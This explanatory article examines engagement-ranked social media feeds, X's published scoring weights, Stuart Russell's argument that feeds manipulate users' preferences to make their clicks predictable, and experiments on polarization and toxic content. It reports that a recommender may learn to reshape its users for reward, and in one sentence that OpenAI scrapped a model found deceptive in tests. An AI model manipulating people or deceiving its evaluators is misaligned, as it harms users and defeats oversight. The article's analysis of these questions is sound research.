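# Do engagement-optimizing recommender systems show the harm of fixed objectives?

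## How does a recommender decide what to show, and what does it optimize?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the posts, videos or products each user sees. Amazon introduced the first large, widely known recommender in the late 1990s to suggest products, and Netflix followed in 2000 with films. Social media companies adopted them only in the 2010s. Before that, a Facebook or Twitter feed held mostly what a user's friends and followed accounts had posted or shared, with the newest near the top. Recommenders now order the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter), and they fill a growing part of those feeds with posts by strangers.

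Most of these systems rank by engagement, which means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and others argue that they are a present-day example of AI doing harm by pursuing a fixed objective.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, worked out the basic design of the big platforms' recommender systems from research papers, company statements and leaked Facebook documents. In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he concluded that the systems are far more alike than different.

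### From billions of posts to one screen

When a user opens the app, the software first makes a fast, rough selection of a few hundred or a few thousand posts, because scoring every post on the platform would keep the user waiting. In the documentation for the code it released in May, X (2026) describes two pools of candidates. One holds recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other holds posts by strangers, which X finds by converting the user's history and every post into lists of numbers, then picking the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

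Next, a model estimates how likely the user is to like each remaining candidate, reply to it, share it and so on. It bases this estimate on how similar users behaved towards similar posts, and past behaviour matters far more than age or location. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records of their behaviour on over half a million videos. X's model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and in the May version it predicted 15 actions. Four of these count against the post: marking it "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post.

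These predictions are less accurate than the reputation of "the algorithm" suggests. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. Narayanan attributes this to the difficulty of predicting what individuals will do. In the aggregate, he says, the systems are good at identifying what will appeal to a large audience or a niche.

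The software then combines the predictions into one score per post, sorts the posts by score, and adjusts the order. A last filter removes deleted posts, spam and violent material. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code X released in August 2026, 50 posts survive the scoring and 35 reach the screen; the extras replace any that the last filter removes.

The user's responses to those posts become training data for the next version of the model. The model's own ranking biases this data. Posts that nobody saw produce no data, and people pay more attention to the top of a feed, so a like on the first post is weaker evidence of the user's taste than a like on the sixth. Engineers have to correct for that difference.

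### The score

Engagement-based ranking orders posts by a weighted sum of predicted probabilities:

score(user, post) = Σ weight(action) × P(action | user, post)

The sum runs over all the actions the model predicts. P(action | user, post) is the estimated probability that this user will take that action on seeing this post. People at the company choose the weights.

Twitter published its engagement weights in spring 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Narayanan called this the first time a major platform had made its engagement formula public. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* reports a weight of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, which makes a reply worth 27 likes. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, values a reply at 27 retweets and a like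 at half a retweet, which makes a reply worth 54 likes. Twitter edited the file soon after publishing it, which probably explains the difference.

Take two invented posts and ignore every action except likes and replies. Post A is a pleasant photograph: the model gives the user a 0.10 chance of liking it and a 0.002 chance of replying. Post B is an argument, with a 0.03 chance of a like and a 0.02 chance of a reply. With the 2023 weights,

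A = 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.002 = 0.077

B = 0.5 × 0.03 + 13.5 × 0.02 = 0.285

Post B goes well above post A, although the user is more than three times as likely to like A and will most probably reply to neither. The order depends on the weights as much as on the user:

| Weights (like, reply) | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (1, 1) | 0.102 | 0.050 |
| X, August 2026 (0.5, 5) | 0.060 | 0.115 |
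| Twitter, 2023 (0.5, 13.5) | 0.077 | 0.285 |

B ranks above A once a reply is weighted about 3.9 times as much as a like. The model supplies the probabilities but does not set the weights.

In X's August release, the weights apply to the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take each action on a particular post. Readers of the code often mistake them for weights on actions that have already happened. A report had a weight of −234 and a like 0.5, for example, which led some to claim that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the formula doesn't count likes or reports, and that the weight on reports is large because the chance of a report is nearly always tiny and would otherwise not affect the score. The score also doesn't measure audience size. Twitter in 2023 multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warned that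 this didn't mean two to four times the reach, which depends on how users respond once the post starts to spread.

Every large platform also adjusts the results of this sum. In the August version of X's code, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, so that one busy account cannot fill the screen. Posts by strangers keep 75%. The system can also raise one post that few people have seen from a small account to around fifteenth place, to test whether people like it. Because of these adjustments, it is not quite accurate to describe a feed as pure engagement maximization, though the engagement score is still the core of the ranking.

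### What the platforms have disclosed

Outsiders can say more about X than about any other platform, though they learned it in stages. X released code in January 2026. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called it "redacted", and Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported doubts about whether it was useful for auditing. A release in May added a small trained model that anyone can run. In August X published much more, including the weights, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

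X has kept changing the weights. Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, lists the revisions in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. The weight on a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December, in four steps, and a like now weighs 0.708. X has also built labels for posts that fish for replies, and according to its description of the label, predicted replies to such a post do not count. Mick could not confirm that this rule is live, because one switch is missing from the public code. Outsiders face this limit in general, since they can read the code X publishes but cannot observe the system it runs.

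Twitter's first published formula, from 2023, had no term for dwell time, which is how long a user looks at a post without interacting with it. Narayanan thought this was good, since people dwell on trash they would never share. The 2026 system predicts dwell time and gives each second a weight of 0.004, so 25 predicted seconds add as much to a post's score as a 0.2 probability of a like at the August weight.

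Less is public about how Meta, YouTube and TikTok rank content, and what is public is older. Engadget described X as the only major network to have opened any of its recommendation code, and the best general account of the others remains Narayanan's from 2023. Facebook's formula was then a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, adjusted for how close the user was to the person posting. YouTube ranked by expected watch time, counting an ignored video as zero minutes and a video abandoned after a minute as one. TikTok combined likes, comments and play time, and treated whether the user watched to the end as a strong signal. Any of the three may have changed its weights or its whole formula since then.

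### Objectives, proxies and preferences

A fixed objective is a measure that engineers build a system to maximize and that the system itself cannot assess or revise. X's objective is fixed in this sense even though its weights change every few weeks, because people at X make the changes. The ranking software applies the weights it is given and cannot detect when a high-scoring feed is serving someone badly.

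A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people actually want. Companies want revenue, returning users and perhaps some civic good, but they can't reliably trace any of these to the choice of one post at one moment. They can measure engagement for every post, so they use it as a proxy. YouTube's history shows how a proxy can fail. Until 2012 it ranked videos by click rate, and uploaders responded with lurid thumbnails. The company then switched to watch time, which is a better proxy but still an indirect measure of what it wants.

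Revealed preferences are what a person's behaviour suggests they want, and stated preferences are what they say they want when asked. The two differ when someone watches a video of a street fight to the end but would tell a friend they want fewer such videos. Engagement formulas mostly use revealed preferences, though a "not interested" button adds some information about stated preferences.

A myopic recommender chooses items only for the user's immediate response. The weighted sum is myopic because every term concerns what the user will do with this post now. Reinforcement learning (RL) instead trains a system to choose actions that maximize reward summed over many steps. An RL recommender could skip the most clickable video today to show one that brings the user back tomorrow. It would also receive more reward if the user changed in any way that made later clicks more likely. Such a change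 is a preference shift only if the user comes to want something different. Seeing different posts or learning of a new band is not enough by itself.

### How to read the experiments

People who spend hours on social media differ from people who do not in age, mood, politics and much else, so comparing the two groups reveals little about the feed's effects. Random assignment avoids this problem by letting chance decide who gets which feed. The groups then start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so any later difference beyond what chance would produce comes from the feed.

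*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested alternative feed rankings on people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer. Participants installed a browser extension that could rearrange all three feeds. The researchers randomly assigned each person either the platforms' normal ranking or one of five alternatives, which ran for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Of 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and answered at least one survey, and the last survey received 3,739 responses. Dropout, the usual weakness of such studies, biases the comparison if one feed drives away a different sort of person than another does. The researchers checked for this and found no sign of it.

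Stray and colleagues mainly measured affective polarization, the gap between a person's warmth towards their own political side and towards the other. This is distinct from disagreement about issues such as taxes or abortion. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale on which people rate their warmth towards a group from 0 to 100 degrees. Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50. Stray and colleagues combined the thermometer with questions about social distance, or how close people are willing to be to members of the other side.

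Researchers often report results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of the usual spread between people, so that readers can compare results from different scales, such as a mood questionnaire and a thermometer. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is a small effect. The five alternative rankings together lowered the polarization index by 0.027 SD. On a bell curve, that would move a person from the exact middle of the group past about 1% of its members, toward the less polarized end. On the thermometer, the gap shrank by about 1.5 degrees. The team compares this with the long-run rise in American polarization of about 0.6 degrees a year, which makes the reduction equal to about two and a half years of that rise. Both descriptions are accurate, but the SD figure is the better guide to how much any one participant changed, which matters when a headline gives only the figure in years. Statistical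 significance concerns whether chance could easily have produced a result, not how large the result is, and a large enough study can detect a very small effect.

The conclusions an experiment supports also depend on what it changes. Some experiments test an algorithm by keeping everyone on the platform and giving one group a different ranking, often a chronological feed, which shows only posts from followed accounts, newest first. Others test access, typically by paying people to deactivate their accounts for some weeks. Deactivation removes the ranking, but also contact with friends, the news, the advertisements and the habit of reaching for the phone. If people feel better afterwards, the platform as a whole did them some harm, but the ranking may or may not be the reason. An experiment that changes only the ranking and finds no effect does not rule out that the platform does harm in other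 ways.

Both designs usually change the ranking only for scattered individuals. Creators still write posts for the old ranking, and a participant's friends still see the old feed. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to have larger effects if a platform adopted them for everyone, partly because creators would then have a reason to post differently. That is plausible, but an experiment on individual users cannot test it.

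## What exactly is claimed about these systems?

The best-known version of the claim takes up about a page of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of machines more capable than people. Russell offers it as "just an inkling of the fire we're playing with".

Russell writes that feed algorithms are not particularly intelligent but directly influence billions of people. Companies typically design them to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items presented. Russell argues that the way to do this is to change what users like, rather than present what they already like: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." The software can then supply items that the user will probably click on, and the company earns more. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in their clicks, so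 the algorithm tends to push users towards the extremes. (Russell allows that some articles may reliably attract die-hard centrists, but finds them hard to imagine.) Nobody has to program this, because the algorithm learns to alter its environment, here the user's mind, in whatever way brings more reward. He lists the consequences as including the resurgence of fascism, the breakdown of the social contract beneath democracies, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO, though he grants that some people also contributed.

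The step about predictability is the least intuitive, so here is an invented example. Suppose a user wants football videos on a random half of days and cooking videos on the rest. The user clicks on 20% of the videos of the kind they want that day and on none of the others. A recommender that cannot predict which kind they want gets clicks on 10% of its videos, whichever kind it shows. If the user loses interest in cooking and wants football every day, the rate rises to 20%. The user is no keener on videos than before, but the recommender no longer picks the wrong kind half the time.

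This example would work as well with football as with fascism. To get from predictability to political extremism, Russell needs a further premise, that extreme views make people's clicks more predictable than other enthusiasms do. He states this premise in a single sentence. It may be true, but someone who watches only cricket is also very easy to predict.

### What the example is for

Russell criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it. He traces the worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt should be sure it is the purpose they really want. A more capable machine makes such a mistake worse because it achieves the wrong objective more completely.

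Most illustrations of the point are either legends, such as stories in which someone uses a third wish to undo the first two, or involve machines that do not exist yet. Russell presents social media as a case that has already happened. He calls it "just a foretaste" of what more intelligent systems would do with a badly chosen objective.

Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. These machines would ask permission, accept correction and let people switch them off. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Russell holds that a better formula would not be enough, because nobody can include and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat in advance, or even know what the right ones are. By that standard, a feed formula is still a fixed objective even if it has fifty terms.

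### How Russell has restated it

In October 2021 Russell told the Guardian that the danger was "unfolding now". According to Davis's report of the interview, *'Yeah, we're spooked'* (2021), Russell described algorithms that brainwash users so that their choices become more predictable and bring in more money from clicks.

That winter Russell gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, a series of public talks on radio. He was the first computer scientist chosen to give them, according to *Stuart Russell* (2021), a notice from CHAI, the research centre he founded at Berkeley. A review in the Church Times (2021) picked out social media as the one area where people can already see an objective pursued with a machine's single-mindedness. Computing's *Social media* quotes Russell as saying in the lectures that the algorithms "don't even know that humans exist or have minds", and reports his view that more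 sophisticated ones could manipulate people far more effectively. He added that these simple algorithms cannot protect themselves from being switched off, but that corporations protect them.

He gave his fullest account soon afterwards, in an interview with the World Economic Forum (2022), and was more careful there than in the book. Asked how AI drives polarization, he began by saying that "we actually don't know the answer", because the companies keep the relevant data to themselves. Outsiders had anecdotes and some data sets, which he called suggestive but not conclusive. He instead based his claim about the mechanism on "the mathematical models that we built", in which algorithms learn to manipulate people.

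In the same World Economic Forum interview, Russell explained how that learning would work. The algorithm represents a person only as a click history, perhaps the last hundred or thousand items and which ones the person clicked. From many such histories it learns a policy, a rule for choosing the next item, that maximizes the rate of clicking over the long term. Russell compared this to planning a trip to San Francisco, which begins with getting out of a chair. A single item has very little effect, but hundreds of nudges a day can change someone a great deal.

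Russell's book assumes that the software gives weight to later clicks, though this is easy to miss. A myopic recommender, such as one that ranks by X's published formula, has no incentive to plan ahead, so whether deployed systems have the incentive Russell describes depends on how companies train them.

Russell's wording was looser in the interview, where he spoke of making people "more susceptible" to clicking as well as more predictable. These are different changes. Suppose the user in the earlier example still alternates between football and cooking but now clicks on 40% of the videos that suit the day. The recommender's click rate again rises from 10% to 20%, but the user is as hard to predict as before. It would be alarming for a recommender to change its users for profit this way, but it would not be making them more predictable.

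getAbstract's *Human Compatible AI*, an undated summary of an interview Russell gave to the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, adds two points. One is clickbait: the systems learned to promote headlines that people tap on and then dislike, and even respected newspapers now write them. The other is a more general principle, that hard optimization of an incomplete objective pushes whatever the objective leaves out to extreme values. That principle is broader than the argument about predictability, and it could hold even if extremists turned out to be no more predictable than anyone else.

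Russell was still making the general case in October 2026, when he spoke to The Information for *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* after OpenAI scrapped a model that had proved deceptive in tests. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report of the interview, he called perfect alignment with human goals unattainable. He said the standard model worked well in laboratories, where a robot could do little more than roll to the lift or greet a visitor, but fails when a system has many more options and acts in the real world.

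### Four claims

Russell's page contains at least four claims, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

| Claim | Would support it | Would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy claim: engagement is a poor proxy for what users want | Users say they prefer a feed that they engage with less | On reflection, users endorse the posts that engagement ranks highest |
| Preference claim: feeds change users' preferences or opinions | People randomly assigned to different feeds later choose differently from the same menu | Long experiments on heavy users find no difference |
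| Predictability claim: feeds do this because changed users are more predictable and so click more | Changed users are easier to predict, and a recommender trained to ignore later clicks changes them less | Changed users are no easier to predict, or the recommender changes them just as much |
| Harm claim: the result is serious social harm, such as extremism and damage to democracy | Extremism or hostility falls when people get a different feed | It rises just as fast among people who rarely use these feeds |

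The proxy claim is the easiest to test, since researchers can ask people what they want and compare the answers with what the system shows them. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study of X in which the feed's algorithm wrongly counted outrage as interest. This is evidence against using engagement to measure what people want, but it doesn't establish whether anybody's tastes changed.

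If recommender systems change people's preferences through hundreds of small nudges a day, the change should build up over time and be largest in heavy users. A three-week experiment that finds no change is therefore only weak evidence against Russell's preference claim, and the same result from a year-long experiment on heavy users would be much stronger evidence.

The predictability claim is the hardest to establish because it is about why a change happened. A researcher could prove that feeds change people's opinions without learning why the software produced that ranking. The harm claim is hard to test because nobody can randomly assign countries to feeds, and the upheavals Russell lists have other possible causes, including the companies and the users themselves.

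The argument about fixed objectives does not need all four claims. If engagement is a poor proxy and ranking by it causes serious harm, then software is already doing damage by pursuing the wrong measure, even if nobody's preferences change. The predictability claim matters because a system that maximizes clicks from people whose tastes don't change can at worst show them the most tempting things they would already click on. A system that can get more clicks by changing people's tastes is not limited in this way, and it most resembles the future machines Russell worries about.

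### The doubts of 2021

Zach Freitas-Groff, writing as zdgroff (2021), asked the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people concerned about AI risk post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes, but he was surprised by the claim that this was already happening.

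His reason was that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from it would be small and hard to detect against the noise in their behaviour and the much larger gain from showing them what they already like. This holds for one person. If someone engages with 1% of the posts they see, they will engage with about 100 out of 10,000, give or take 10 by chance, so even a 10% increase would be hard to distinguish from luck. But a platform with a billion users can average out this chance variation, at least for changes that many users share. One commenter also replied that if preferences are malleable and the algorithms are strong enough to detect it, the pressure Russell describes should be strong. The commenter thought both conditions probably held.

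Another commenter, Ozzie Gooen, pointed to stories of people transformed by years of partisan news. If news channels can do that, a recommender that steers people to them can too. Freitas-Groff replied that this takes prolonged exposure, so the recommender would have to suggest such videos repeatedly. The clicks on all those videos would count far more toward its objective than any later change in the viewer. He added that he would find it quite scary to be wrong about this.

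The thread contained little direct evidence. The closest was a Facebook paper on using reinforcement learning to manage notifications, which suggested that the company had at least experimented with software that plans ahead. The commenter who found the paper became more worried, but could not tell whether a method that doesn't plan ahead would have worked as well.

### A purpose or a by-product

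A user called reallyeli offered a simpler explanation than Russell's, which is that people click on extreme political content, so software that maximizes clicks shows them more of it. This may well make them more extreme, and they then click on more. The harm could be just as great, but the change in opinions is a by-product, since the software would choose the same posts even if opinions never changed.

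At first reallyeli described the difference as whether the algorithm radicalizes people "intentionally". Sam Clarke objected that it is unclear whether such models have goals at all, and that what matters is whether changing users is a good strategy for scoring well in training. In response reallyeli dropped the word and proposed a counterfactual test, in which extreme content draws as many immediate clicks as it does now but does not make the people who see it any more predictable. If training would still pick the same model, predictability explains nothing about the feed. If training would pick a model that shows less extreme content, the reduction would measure how much of the problem Russell's mechanism accounts for. The guess in the thread was that training would pick the same model, "because extreme political content gets clicks in the short-term too".

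No platform can run that test, because nobody can switch off the effect of political videos on the people who watch them. Researchers can run it in a simulation, and Micah Carroll and colleagues later trained recommenders on simulated users whose preferences shift.

Russell has also used the word "by-product", but in a different sense. In the World Economic Forum interview, he said that polarization was probably a by-product, meaning that the companies had not intended it. He still held that the algorithm changes people because doing so increases engagement. Even that claim was unproven, according to reallyeli.

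### New wants or new information

Freitas-Groff also argued that a recommender can make people more predictable without changing their preferences. It might recommend a YouTube channel that someone had never heard of, and they might then watch every video on it. The recommendation serves the software's objective because they now click more and are easier to predict. But they may always have wanted such a channel and not known where to find one. He read Russell as making a stronger claim, that algorithms change what people want even when their information stays the same.

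He sketched an experiment in which researchers would give one group of people a recommender and another group none, then put both in the same setting and see whether the first group had become more predictable. He admitted that this would not separate a change in preferences from a change in information, since the first group would also have learned things. Researchers would need to tell both groups the same facts before comparing their choices.

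Even that works better for videos than for politics. Gooen thought the line between preferences and information was thin, and asked which side a disagreement about abortion would fall on. Such a disagreement involves both factual beliefs and values, and a feed could influence either. Which one changed may not matter much for the harm claim, because a voter with a new false belief can do as much damage as one whose values have changed. It matters more for the preference claim, because someone who was only misinformed might change back after learning the truth.

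## Do people get what they want when a feed ranks by engagement?

According to the proxy claim, engagement is a poor measure of what users want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of how it can be wrong to infer that someone who scrolls for an hour wants to be there, even though nobody forces them to stay. In the model, this inference fails even for a company that cares only about making its users happy.

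Their everyday example is a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest eats nearly all of them, and the host takes this as a sign of pleasure and refills the bowl. But the guest may have been hoping the host would move it to another table. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

### A user with two selves

The user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and looks at items one after another. Four quantities determine what happens:

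- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as it is interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which then goes on to the next item without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

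A session has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, it gains v − W per item, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. Then it has had enough, but it can only leave when an item fails to tempt the impulsive self. The overrun lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. Adding the phases together gives

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

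The reflective self can foresee the overrun. If the expected benefit is negative, the user doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1. The formulas then give these results for five feeds:

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
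| Very moreish | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both raise the session from 10 items to 14, but one makes the user better off and the other worse off. A company that sees only session lengths cannot tell them apart. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, engagement rises until p is about 0.91, when the user views 20 items and gains nothing. Any further increase makes the user quit "cold turkey", which the company may not expect because engagement had been rising.

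Moreishness is not always bad. Kleinberg and colleagues also consider content that is more valuable when it is more tempting. If v rises steadily from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1, the benefit grows until p is about 0.68 and then falls, while engagement keeps growing until p is about 0.95. Engagement is therefore a good guide to benefit only until p reaches about 0.68.

The model shows that engagement can be a poor proxy for what users want, but it doesn't establish that this happens in practice. It also treats the preferences users have on reflection as their real ones, which someone who thinks an hour of thoughtless fun is worth having may not accept. But the failure doesn't depend on users' preferences changing, because v, q and p describe the content and the preferences stay fixed.

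### What Twitter users said about their tweets

To find out whether the two kinds of preference differ on a real platform, researchers have to ask people about the posts in their own feeds. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and reported the results in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). They disclosed in their 2023 preprint that CHAI, Russell's research centre, funded the work.

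Each participant installed a browser extension that saved the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for them and kept them hidden at first. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read both sets, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they judged the tweet's author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also judged how partisan it was, whether it was hostile to a political out-group, and how it made them feel about each side.

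The chronological set matters because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking, and the comparison removes most of that effect. Positive numbers mean more of the quantity in the algorithm's selection:

| Measure | Algorithm compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
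| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness the reader felt, all tweets | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's feeling about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

The algorithm clearly favoured anger. Its effect on what people said they wanted was much smaller. Participants liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better overall but liked its political tweets less. Twitter's own experiments had already shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. On politics, then, Twitter's ranking went with more use of the site and less of what users said they wanted, as the proxy claim predicts. Across the whole feed, what users did and what they said they wanted weakly agreed.

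The researchers had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry with the algorithm's tweets, because companies test whether their rankings bring users back. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt more of every other emotion on the list, including anger. That result fits a system that selects for strong reactions of any kind better than one that selects for misery.

Milli and colleagues used the answers to build a third feed. They scored each tweet 1, 0 or −1 for "yes", "indifferent" or "no", and kept the ten highest of the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's, but partisanship and hostility fell almost entirely because it left out tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Compared with Twitter's feed, the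 new one did not significantly change how readers felt about either side.

So giving people exactly what they asked for would have put them in something of an echo chamber. This result is less certain than the main audit's findings, because the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person and Twitter's algorithm had chosen half of them. Those tweets may have included few civil ones from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell a lot without the extra tilt towards the reader's own side.

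The audit covered a single period, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The algorithm also influences the chronological baseline, because users follow accounts it has shown them and may learn to write what it rewards. The comparison could therefore understate the algorithm's total effect.

### Values and replies on X

The values people say they live by are a steadier standard than their views of single tweets, which may depend on mood. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares people's values with the posts in their feeds. The researchers recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They used psychologists' standard list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, tradition and concern for nature.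 A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed.

The team looked at all the recent posts from accounts a person followed and measured which values made a post more likely to reach the algorithmic "For You" feed. They then calculated the rank correlation between the order in which the algorithm favoured values and the person's own ranking of them. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders matched exactly, −1 that one was the reverse of the other, and 0 that they were unrelated.

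| | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified, main study | −0.150 | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Same measure, replication | – | −0.199 | +0.037 |

Posts from followed accounts had a correlation of +0.302 with users' values, with no difference between the parties. People had chosen accounts that suited them, but the algorithm tended to pick posts from those accounts that went against their values. This tendency was weak and appeared mainly among Democrats. For Republicans, the correlation between the algorithm's choices and users' values was close to zero in both studies and changed sign between them. Participants thought the feed matched their values better than it did on this measure.

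Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies lead engagement ranking to show people posts that conflict with their values. Posts that people liked or reposted tended to match their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 for Democrats and +0.06 for Republicans. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but Twitter's 2023 formula weighted predicted replies far more heavily than predicted likes. A Democrat who replied to argue with posts they object to would be shown more of them, and arguing with those would bring still more.

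This explanation is based on 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, of which about 65 (6.8%) were replies. Epstein and colleagues write that the mechanism still needs to be tested causally and with more data. The algorithm promoted posts that expressed tradition, rule-following and the security of society, and demoted posts about caring and nature. A simpler possible explanation is that it did this for everybody, which would suit Republicans better than Democrats even if replies made no difference. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein raised the related possibility that there is simply more right-wing content on X.

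Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave the best support for the reply mechanism. Responding to the study, he said that the system's prediction of replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", and that the company knew angry replies made people see more of it. According to 404 Media, Bier added that this was no longer true. In July X had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends, and he said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. His admission is more convincing than his claim that X fixed the problem, because a company has little reason to invent such a flaw and the article gives no data on the improvement. Whether or not the change worked as he said, the figures from 2024 may not describe X today.

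In the study, people liked and reposted posts they agreed with more readily than posts they objected to, and likes and reposts made up the great majority of engagement. Some accounts of the study go beyond its data, such as Stanford HAI's report that people engage more readily with posts they object to. If there is a problem, it comes from a rare kind of engagement that has a large weight in the ranking, and X could change that weight while still ranking by engagement.

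### What happens when the toxic posts disappear

Both studies describe what an algorithm selected, but neither changed anything to see how users would respond. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. In July 2022, they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension whose purpose they described only vaguely. After two weeks of recording, the extension hid toxic text from 391 randomly chosen participants for six weeks. "Toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that someone might leave the discussion, and the extension hid any text that a classifier predicted at least three in ten human raters would call toxic.

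The extension removed about 7% of posts, comments and replies, usually in under a second and without leaving a gap. The average toxicity of what people saw on their computers fell by 73%. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or about 9%, and time on YouTube by 0.6 minutes, or about 7%. Time on Twitter showed no clear change, though people opened it less often. Facebook served users 27% fewer advertisements and Twitter about 6% fewer, though the Twitter drop was only marginally significant. These counts include any advertisements the extension hid, so the hiding itself did not cause the drop.

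The effect on overall engagement was small, at 0.054 SD on an index of nine measures. The drop across all three platforms is significant only at the 10% level when uncertainty is estimated in a more common way, by grouping all of each person's days together. The drop on Facebook is more certain.

The platforms' algorithms did not react to the hiding, so this was a test of content and not of ranking. It shows that a system that maximizes engagement has a reason to keep toxic posts in the feed. It cannot show how strongly the platforms' rankings actually favoured them. (Participants also wrote less toxic posts themselves, which bears on how feeds teach people what to post.)

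Users spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly other social media such as Reddit, which nearly equals the time they no longer spent on Facebook and YouTube. This makes it harder to conclude that the toxic posts had been wasting people's time. A defender of revealed preferences could say that the extension made the three platforms duller, and that people went elsewhere for what they were missing. A final survey found no significant effect on participants' wellbeing or on what they would pay to keep the extension, but only about half of them answered, so it could easily have missed an effect.

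To separate interest from benefit, the team showed posts to another 4,120 people in a survey experiment. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, a relative increase of 18%, although they earned nothing by doing so. The researchers also asked participants how much they would have to be paid to read similar posts again. There was suggestive evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one. They asked for no more money to read a post that was full of swearing but not hateful than to read a clean one, and they found it more entertaining. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues still report in the abstract, as revised in May 2026, that toxic posts arouse curiosity, but they no longer mention welfare there.

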